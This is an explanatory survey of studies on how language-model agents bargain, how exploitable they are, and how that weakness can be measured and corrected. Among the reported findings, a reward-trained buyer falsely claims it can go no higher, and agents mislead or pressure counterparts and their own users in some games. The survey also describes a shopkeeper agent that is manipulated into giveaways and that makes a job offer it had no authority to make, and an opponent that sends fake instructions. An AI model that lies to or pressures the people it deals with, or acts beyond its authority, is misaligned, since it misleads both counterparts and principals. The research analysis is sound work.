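In the Cournot game, two firms choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price for both. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. The smallest Granite model consistently bid this way and beat much larger models. Its average over the five games was the third highest of the ten models.

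Across the study, the correlation between size and payoff was 0.37. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. It became −0.54 when the researchers included running cost, using this formula:

score = (payoff + saving) / 2

The score gives equal weight to payoff, which runs from 0 to 1, and cost saving, which is 1 for the cheapest model and 0 for the most expensive. If the most expensive model has a payoff of 0.49 and the cheapest has 0.26, their scores are 0.245 and 0.63. The cheapest model scores higher because of the weight on cost, even though it plays worse. If a firm can gain an extra $500 on a purchase by spending another 50 cents on its agent, the added cost is negligible. The negative correlation therefore reflects value for money under one choice of weights and doesn't show that larger models play worse.

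The games also involve no haggling, as each player just chooses a move, a quantity or a bid. Even so, the Chicken result illustrates how a model can score well on average and still be exploitable. Granite 4.1 3B got the best score by never taking the aggressive option, which avoided crashes. An opponent that knew this could take that option every time and always come out ahead.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models on 22 social games, from secret-role games to card trading. The models' overall ratings correlated strongly (0.79) with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their ratings in economic games, which include bargaining, were almost uncorrelated with those scores (−0.05). GPT-5 mini was one of the top two models overall, but in bargaining it accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half.

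Accepting less than half of the surplus is often the right decision. He et al. compare only which player finished with more, so a seller that accepted 8 of a surplus of 20 would lose the match. If the seller refused and the talks failed, both sides would get nothing and the match would be a tie. A model that maximises its own profit can therefore get a poor rating. Some of the missing correlation with general ability may come from this scoring rather than from any weakness in the models.

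A specialised program can also bargain well without any general ability. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a study by researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for each other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. Moving a blue chip from a player who valued it at $0.20 to one who valued it at $0.90 would create a joint gain of $0.70.

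In games with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the maximum joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Statistical agents that revised their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal reached up to 80% in some versions of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, both newer than GPT-4o, could not reliably propose valid trades. Each group contained only one type of player, so the experiment can't show whether the statistical agents would have exploited people or language models.

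### Habits that change between versions

If bargaining habits followed general ability, they should change in a predictable direction with each new version of a model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested this with 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models scored similarly in competitive games, where they came close to what theory recommends, but very differently in games that allow cooperation.

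One of these was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% to 6.3% between OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The later and larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline at OpenAI may be mostly limited to its small models.

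Players are easiest to exploit in the last of the ten rounds, because neither can punish the other for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in that round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. A counterpart that defects against Claude in that round earns about 3.3 on average, while Claude earns about 0.4. If both defect, each earns 1.

We can't infer from this that Claude is a soft bargainer. Affonso found that models which cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining with other models. To learn how a new version will bargain, a firm has to test it on bargaining.

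*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models, including the newest in this literature. Among the ten were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on. A pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's ask.

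| Model | Gains achieved when agents knew only the rankings | Gains achieved when agents knew exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact values, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less. If a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 55 and a buyer with a limit of 60 bids 45, they don't trade and the surplus of 20 is lost. Claude Opus 5.5 lost much more surplus this way than Sonnet 5, a lower model from the same company. Both sides lose when a trade fails, so this is inefficiency and not exploitation, but it shows that a stronger model can do worse in a simple market.

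Erdogan and colleagues also had two copies of each model bargain over one item in up to six messages. When both copies knew both reservation prices, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus fairly evenly. Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of it when they spoke first and 17.4% when the buyer did. The paper gives higher scores to more even splits, but Grok's bargaining is not obviously worse by the standard of game theory. The party that speaks first also makes the last offer, in the fifth message, so if it is purely self-interested, it should ask for nearly everything, as in the Ultimatum Game.

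Claude Sonnet 5 also made the more basic mistake of trying to accept offers worse than no deal. It did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit, but never when it knew both limits. Loss-making deals had already disappeared among the strongest models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, so progress on one test doesn't guarantee that a later model will pass another.

### Average profit and worst-case loss

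Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the choice of counterpart. Average results against ordinary counterparts can improve while the worst result stays the same or declines.

In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, 200 of the 600 listings had no price that suited both sides, so the right outcome for those was no deal. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its own minimum in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. The average covers five opponents with equal numbers of negotiations, so o3 accounts for all of it (11.5 / 5 = 2.3). Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with a rate of 9.5% against o3 and an average of 1.9%.

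Without o3 in the tournament, a tester would have reported that neither model ever sold at a loss. o3 was a tougher buyer than the rest, though it had not practised against these sellers or been told to find their weaknesses.

GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, none of which accepted a loss-making contract, but it lost money on average to the practised opponent of Wang, Politi and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different games and the practised opponent could send fake instructions. Still, GPT-5.2 did well against ordinary counterparts and lost to a determined one. Superhuman Go programs have likewise lost to much weaker players.

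An improvement in average profit can come with a larger exploitability gap. Suppose an old seller agent earns 8 from the benchmark buyer and 5 from the buyer that exploits it best. Its successor earns 13 and 4. The successor is better for ordinary sales, but its gap has grown from 3 to 9. This could happen because the new agent pays closer attention to what buyers write, which helps it charge eager buyers more but also gives a dishonest buyer more ways to influence the price.

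An agent can also do worse because its opponents improve. If a seller keeps the same agent for two years while its customers upgrade theirs, the seller may start to lose money on sales that used to be safe, as GPT-4.1 did against o3.

A tester could check whether exploitability shrinks as models improve by training a new opponent against each of four successive versions of one model, with the same search budget, and comparing the exploitability gaps. A second round, in which the opponent's underlying model also improves, would show whether the tested model's defences improve as fast as the opponent's attacks. There seems to be no published test of this kind for language models in bargaining.

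### How old the tested models are

Even careful studies soon become dated because most people stop using the models they tested. The table lists a recent model from each of the main studies, with its release date and its age in December 2026.

| Study | Recent model tested | Released | Age | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3 months | Copies of itself |
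| Affonso | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 9 months | Other models, copies and fixed strategies |
| Mammadli and colleagues | Qwen3.5 35B | February 2026 | 10 months | Other small and medium-sized models |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 months | Other models and copies |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 months | Other models and copies |
| Anthropic (*Project Deal*) | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 13 months | Other Claude agents |
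| He and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 16 months | Other models |
| Bergemann and colleagues | o3 | April 2025 | 20 months | Other models and copies |
| *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 31 months | Copies of itself |

In PieArena, the students faced GPT-5, which is about four months older than GPT-5.2.

None of the studies in the table covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026. Erdogan and colleagues come closest, but they tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 only against copies of themselves. Their results show how well two similar agents trade with each other, but not how much either would lose to a counterpart that had studied it.

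## Finding the cause of a weakness and correcting it

Suppose a seller agent accepts 46 for an item that costs it 40, from a buyer who would have paid 60. The agent may not have had a good estimate of how much the buyer would pay. It may have had one but failed to use it to make better offers. Or its training or instructions may have led it to aim for a quick, friendly deal rather than the highest price.

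To tell these causes apart, a tester can extend the earlier comparison between a bare prompt and a stated aim by also revealing the buyer's limit, alone or together with the aim. The results might look like this:

| Cause | No change | Limit revealed | Aim stated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the limit | 46 | 55 | 46 | 55 |
| Knew but didn't use it | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Wasn't trying to win | 46 | 46 | 54 | 55 |

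The first agent needs better information, the second needs training or a program that calculates its offers, and the third needs clearer instructions. An agent whose price never moves might also be ignoring the stated aim. To check, the tester can show a separate copy of the agent two replies to the buyer and ask which would earn the seller more. If the copy picks the right one, the agent can judge offers well enough but doesn't use that judgement when it negotiates.

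In TERMS-Bench, revealing the counterpart's type closed most of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's result and the best possible one, but almost none of the gap for GPT-4o-mini. The two models therefore resemble the first and second rows of the table, respectively.

### The ten-term car sale

The car sale in which a seller did worse after seeing the buyer's priorities was part of a larger experiment by Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce. Besides the price, delivery date and warranty, the two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, service plan and accessories. The researchers scored each side with a weighted sum of the terms, where 0 was as good as walking away and 1 was that side's ideal contract.

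An informed agent saw the other side's priorities sorted into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt also advised it to demand something in return for every concession. The team ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions:

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
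| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, its score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is too large to be due to chance. But these averages appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. The safest conclusion is that the information did not help the seller, although it should have.

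The informed sellers had taken in the buyers' priorities. Another language model read the reasoning traces and extracted each agent's beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Accuracy among informed buyers passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. Among informed sellers it rose more slowly, but still went well above that of uninformed sellers. Because the priorities were in the prompt, this shows that the agents paid attention to them, but not that they could have worked them out unaided.

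To see what the agents did with this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one:

concession = sum of max(0, d·Δ) over the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side

own gain = average of s·Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is the change in the offer on one term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants that term raised and −1 if it believes the other side wants it lowered. The sign s is +1 if the agent itself wants the term raised and −1 if it wants it lowered.

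Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. It cuts the price by 0.1 and the delivery time by 0.2, a concession of 0.3. The two terms that matter most to the seller are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it also cuts the allowance by 0.3, its gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1. If it leaves the allowance alone, its gain is −0.05, and it has conceded without getting anything back.

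When agents made concessions, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. The informed side tended to get the least in return. But the measure makes agents look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts a price cut both as a concession and as a loss on one of the seller's main terms, and it doesn't count a reward that arrives in the buyer's next offer.

The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

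In 123 deals for sedans, the opening price predicted the final price much better than the weight either side placed on price did. Like the correlations in earlier anchoring studies, this doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one. The prompts may also have affected the final price, because they included a sample offer of $35,000, exactly halfway between the lowest price available to the seller and the highest available to the buyer.

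Cosentino and colleagues then tried a correction. Before each offer, both agents had to make a plan that named a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package combining the two. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The deals were also no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest contract that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. In one negotiation, each side's plan made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a better down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

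The researchers conclude that the agents knew what the other side wanted but couldn't build a strategy on it. Their results don't fully rule out the third cause, that the agents weren't trying to win. Both sides' prompts included the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to consider accepting any reasonable offer. But Qwen buyers resisted the other side's wishes while Qwen sellers went along with them, so these lines can't be the whole explanation. Rerunning the informed-seller condition without the lines would show how much they mattered.

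### Agreeableness, lack of practice and vague instructions

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests that this training may lead agents to concede too early, but does not test the idea. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports that GPT-4o tends to make "concessionary, acceptance-seeking proposals", which would fit this explanation but also several others.

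A direct test would compare the same model before and after this training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs. In games with several rounds, including bargaining, the earlier version predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the later version usually predicted them better. The training changes how models predict people's decisions, but the experiment didn't measure how the models themselves bargain. To measure that, both versions would have to sell the same goods to the same buyers. If only the later version gives in early, the training is the likely cause.

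The best evidence that training can create a weakness comes from Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*. They used the game from AREG in which one agent asks for money and the other has $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone and almost never refuses anything. With the same prompt and opponents, the fine-tuned model gave away 84% of the money, up from 12% before. It conceded something in its first reply in 71% of games, up from 14%.

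Training also reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's loss rate from 95% to 1%, after the team taught it to imitate two agents that never lost. But the holder in this game has nothing to gain from a deal, so always refusing is nearly perfect play. A purchasing agent with the same habit of refusing could turn down good offers.

Across 1,049 games between 15 agents, which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. This suggests looking for the cause in the agent that gives in, but none of the askers had practised against a particular target. The opponent that Wang, Politi and colleagues trained against each target earned far more after practice, so the asker can matter much more than these figures imply.

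An agent may also seem agreeable because it is uncertain. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested how often eight models adopted a user's claim under pressure. On hard puzzles, they adopted the claim in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and in 3.5% when they could. The kind of pressure made little difference. A tester could look for the same pattern in bargaining by giving the agent a way to check the counterpart's claims. If it then concedes much less, it had been conceding because it lacked information. Extra information didn't have this effect in the car sale, although a preference, unlike a puzzle, has no correct answer.

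Another possible cause is that models have had little practice against opponents with conflicting interests. Practice with a reward for profit helps, as the next experiment shows, but it also gives the agent a new aim. To separate the effects of experience and aim, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same negotiations, rewarding one for profit and the other for reaching a deal. If both earned more afterwards, the model had lacked experience, but if only the copy rewarded for profit did, the aim would matter more. Experience alone may not be enough, since Bergemann and colleagues found that training through live negotiation made their agents too eager to close deals.

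Vague instructions are the easiest cause to test. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a simulated user who had the same preferences and had to approve the final deal. The results below show how the agent's average payoff changed compared with having only the written description.

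| User | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| Available throughout | +13.7% |
| Available only before the negotiation | +7.0% |
| Present but gives only neutral replies | −0.3% |

The user's replies raised the payoff, so some agents were earning less than they could because of how they learned what their user wanted. Payoffs rose by 36% in a simple sale but didn't change significantly in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where agents have to find trades that help both sides. The effect also varied by agent, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance.

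Having a user to consult also made agents about twice as likely to mislead or pressure the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. In 14.3% of games, they misled or pressured their own user. This happened even when the user gave only neutral replies, and agents that behaved this way didn't earn more.

### Training on bargaining rewards

If the agent isn't trying to get a good price, developers can reward it for getting one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* did this for a Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters. A program could calculate the reward after each negotiation without asking anyone to judge the conversation:

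reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is 60 and the seller's cost is 40, the buyer gets a reward of 0.75 for a price of 45. A failed negotiation gives a reward of 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. If the budget is 40 and the seller's cost is 60, the buyer's best option is to walk away.

Training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open with lower offers. By round 20, its offers were so low that many sellers refused to deal. The buyer then raised its offers for about ten rounds. After that, it lowered them again but kept sellers talking for longer, and it reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations. The table compares the results on 128 new products.

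| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0% |

One product was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and told the seller this was its maximum. After training, it opened at $10, went up to $25, and bought at $30 after saying "I can go no higher." This was untrue, since it had $26 left. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained on profit also became less honest.

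The trained buyer also lost more deals against a tougher seller. With GPT-5.4 selling, it closed 75% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still had the higher average reward. On these figures, GPT-5.4 would be the better choice only if each failed deal cost the principal roughly 1.4 times the surplus. A failed deal could cost a factory that much if production will stop without the part. The factory's owner should train the buyer with a penalty for failed deals instead of a reward of zero.

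None of the sellers in this experiment learned from the buyer's habits, so the exploitability gap is unknown. A seller who noticed that the buyer calls a price final while nearly half its budget is unspent could hold out for a higher price. Piche and colleagues, by contrast, checked their cooperative agents against newly trained opponents.

### Restricting messages and prices

A negotiation protocol restricts what agents can do but leaves the model itself unchanged. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested one with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two copies of the same model divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first copy valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. Giving each copy all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

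In the first condition, the agents wrote freely. In the second, they had to send offers and acceptances in a fixed format. In the third, a program also checked each message, returned any that broke the rules, and flagged offers that were worse for the sender than the sender's last offer. Each model played 30 games per condition. The last three columns show the average value of completed deals as a share of the maximum, with the standard deviation in brackets.

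| Model | Agreement, free text | Agreement, fixed format | Value, free text | Value, fixed format | Value, format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 100% | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93% | 100% | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

The improvement in the agreement rate is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the smaller model's three free-text negotiations that were recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed, so the true free-text rate was about 97%. The format helped Scout find better trades, but the smaller model still did little better than an even split. Adding the checks mainly made results more consistent.

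The same paper shows that models can play badly even when the rules are good. In a Vickrey auction, Scout bid the item's exact value, which is the best possible bid, in all 30 games, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The item went to the right bidder every time, so a tester who checked only who won it would have missed the difference.

A protocol is less risky than retraining because it doesn't reward the agent for lying. But it only catches violations of its written rules, so a threat or a false claim in the correct format will pass every check.

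*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a method for negotiating freight prices in which a fixed program calculates every number and the language model, if there is one, only writes the messages. This method suits an agent that understands the other side but makes poor offers. If the program ignores the wording of messages, a sad story or a fake official notice can't change the price. But a counterpart can still exploit the program's rules, such as always meeting the buyer halfway.

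### Redirecting the harm in a threat

Surrogate goals address a narrower problem, the damage done when someone carries out a threat. Take the earlier customer who demands $1,000 and threatens to publicise a complaint, which would cost the customer $600 and the principal $5,000. The principal instructs its agent to take a threat to burn $600 of the customer's own money as seriously as the threat to publicise. The customer can then make that threat instead. Carrying it out would cost the customer the same, and it is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and the customer burns the money, the principal loses nothing.

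Suppose the agent gives in to 40% of these threats and the customer carries out 30% of those the agent refuses. The table shows the average result per threat.

| Threat | Principal pays | Harm to principal | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicise the complaint | $400 | $900 | $292 |
| Burn $600 | $400 | $0 | $292 |

The surrogate goal cuts the principal's average loss from $1,300 to $400 without making the customer worse off, which a policy of never paying would do. But the surrogate goal doesn't make the agent less willing to pay, so an agent that gives in too easily still needs another correction.

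The agent has to respond equally to both threats. If it cared less about burned money, the customer would go back to threatening the principal, and if it cared more, it would be easier to exploit. The customer must also believe that the agent cares, and even then has no reason to switch, because both threats are equally profitable. The principal could give the customer a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this would change how the agent treats customers who have never heard of the surrogate goal.

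Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond equally. GPT-4 had drafted their 101 scenarios, which the researchers then filtered and corrected. Besides the ordinary and pointless threats described earlier, each scenario contained a threat to burn money that cost the threatener as much as the ordinary one. The team compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
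- **Fine-tuning** trained the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- **The three-step method** used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- **The three-step method with a fine-tuned translator** added training for the second step.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original rate most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5's three-step results are unreliable because it often refused to translate the threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 scenarios.

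The team also tested whether the methods changed behaviour they should have left alone. It used 1,216 scenarios in which someone or something might burn money without any threat, as when a bush fire approaches a house full of cash. A model that cares about burned money in general might waste effort trying to save it. With the three-step method, the chance that a model would step in changed by about 1–5 percentage points. With the single prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it didn't, and with fine-tuning it changed by about 9. The single prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some general ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

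The three-step method had the fewest side effects because most messages pass through it unchanged. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model answers the original message with no mention of surrogate goals. If it finds one, the model that responds receives only the translated threat, so it can't reason that burning money would do the principal no harm. Detection and translation can still go wrong, but a tester can check each step separately.

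In these scenarios, the agent could only give in or refuse. Real threats are harder to translate when the agent has other choices, such as running advertisements to repair the damage. The customer might also pretend to burn money, and so carry out the threat without losing anything, unless the agent required proof that the money was gone. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the target's side, so nobody yet knows whether AI agents that make threats would switch to the harmless kind.

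## Deciding what an agent may negotiate alone

None of these corrections removes every weakness, so a firm using an agent has to decide which deals the agent may close alone. Trials with real goods are a useful guide because customers try things no tester planned.

### An AI shopkeeper

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

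The customers were Anthropic employees, and they didn't need sophisticated tactics to talk the agent into handing out many discount codes. Many other customers then used those discounts to get their own quotes lowered. The agent also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

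Some of the shop's losses did not come from customers exploiting the agent. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Nobody gained from that mistake, unlike the discounts, which anyone could get by asking. The agent did refuse requests for harmful items, so its weakness was specific to money.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Quoted prices and waiting times increased, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

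Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. The second agent refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got money out of the shop in other ways. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

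The second-phase agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper eventually announced that a member of staff had won the chief executive's job.

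Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory.

It is hard to say which changes improved the shop's profits, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, while customers spending large sums might have kept trying.

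### Agents that trade for people

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 people $100 each for *Project Deal*, the market for employees' belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and their agents then traded without consulting them. In the one market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Across the four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller's agent instead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's agent. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. Opus may have gained part of this advantage by finding better opportunities rather than by haggling better. Anthropic notes that the result resembles Zhu, Sun and colleagues' 2025 findings on model size and negotiating ability.

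Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. A firm therefore can't rely on its users to report that their agent is losing them money.

An agent can give away its position before bargaining starts. In one sale between two agents running on Opus, the buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65. A seller's agent that used that information would probably have held out for more. Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a single question would have prevented.

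Anthropic did not make this market especially competitive or adversarial, and it says the lack of human involvement doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

*Project Swap*, from September 2026, involved books instead of money. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that 201 employees in six offices took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the rest also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus raised the score by six times as much.

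According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, an agent with this little information could win every negotiation and get the wrong book for its principal.

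### Anthropic's talks with law firms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, describes the company as weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how far it should distrust other agents, since Anthropic wants it to be sceptical without becoming paranoid.

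Anthropic has also explored asking users to sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. Such a document could state the principal's aim and which facts the agent must keep private, such as a budget of $100, but signing it doesn't make the agent follow the rules.

*Project Swap* draws on the rules for human representatives. As Colliander summarises the argument, American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. The exam would need to include opponents that have practised against the agent, and the agent would have to retake it after each update.

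### From a test result to an expected loss

Take the seller agent whose item costs it 40 and which gets 52 from an ordinary buyer but 43 from one that has learned its habits. Its exploitability gap is 9. A firm can turn this into an expected loss:

expected loss = number of sales × share of hostile buyers × gap

If the firm makes 10,000 sales a year and 5% of buyers are hostile, it loses 10,000 × 0.05 × 9 = 4,500 a year. It would otherwise earn 120,000, so it might reasonably ignore the problem. If the trick spreads and 60% of buyers use it, the loss rises to 54,000, or 45% of the profit.

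The firm should compare the agent with whatever would replace it. Suppose a salesperson sells at 53 on average, resists the trick, and costs 3 per sale, which leaves a profit of 10. Ignoring its running costs, the agent earns 12 minus 9 times the share of buyers who are hostile, so it earns more than the salesperson if that share is below about 22%.

The hostile share is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on the weakness. A trick that saves buyers $9 is more likely to spread than one that saves them 50 cents. The gap is also uncertain, since a longer search might find a more damaging trick. A firm should calculate the loss for several hostile shares instead of relying on the share it sees in the first month.

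### Why a trick works on every copy

Imagine a firm with 100 salespeople, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of falling for a particular trick. On average five of them will fall for it, and it is very unlikely that 15 will. A buyer who has heard of the trick still has to find one of those five. If the firm uses 100 copies of one model instead, and there is a 5% chance that the model falls for the trick, then usually no copy does, but sometimes all of them do. The average number is still five. The worst case is far worse, and a buyer can find out whether the trick works by trying it once. (In practice copies don't always respond identically, but a buyer who fails can often start a new conversation.)

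A trick that saves little on each purchase can still be worth finding, because it can be published and repeated. If someone spends $300 to find a trick that saves $9 per purchase and posts it online, 1,000 people who each use it once save $9,000 in total. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic warned that problems could cascade if many agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons.

Salespeople who lose money this way can also warn their colleagues, but a model doesn't normally carry a lesson from one customer's conversation to the next unless someone adds it to the instructions or software. The first shopkeeper went back to offering discounts even after announcing it would stop.

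### Price limits outside the model

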